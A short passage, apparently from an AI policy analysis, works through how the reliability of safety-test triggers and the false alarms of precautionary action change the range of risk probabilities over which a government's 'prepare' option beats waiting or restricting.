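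Suppose that in the worked example, the loss from preparing is 50 only if the triggers work, and a missed trigger leads to a loss of 100, the same as waiting. If tests miss 30% of dangerous systems, preparing is the best choice only when *p* is between about 8% and 17%, instead of between 6% and 26%. If they miss more than 58%, preparing is never the best choice, and the government should either wait or restrict.

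Developers can miss fewer dangerous systems by acting whenever they cannot rule out a danger, as OpenAI did in August and several companies had done in 2025. Like a more sensitive sepsis alert, this approach produces more false alarms. If these raised the loss for preparing when AI proves manageable from 3 to 5, and the triggers never failed, preparing would be best only when *p* was between 9% and 20%.
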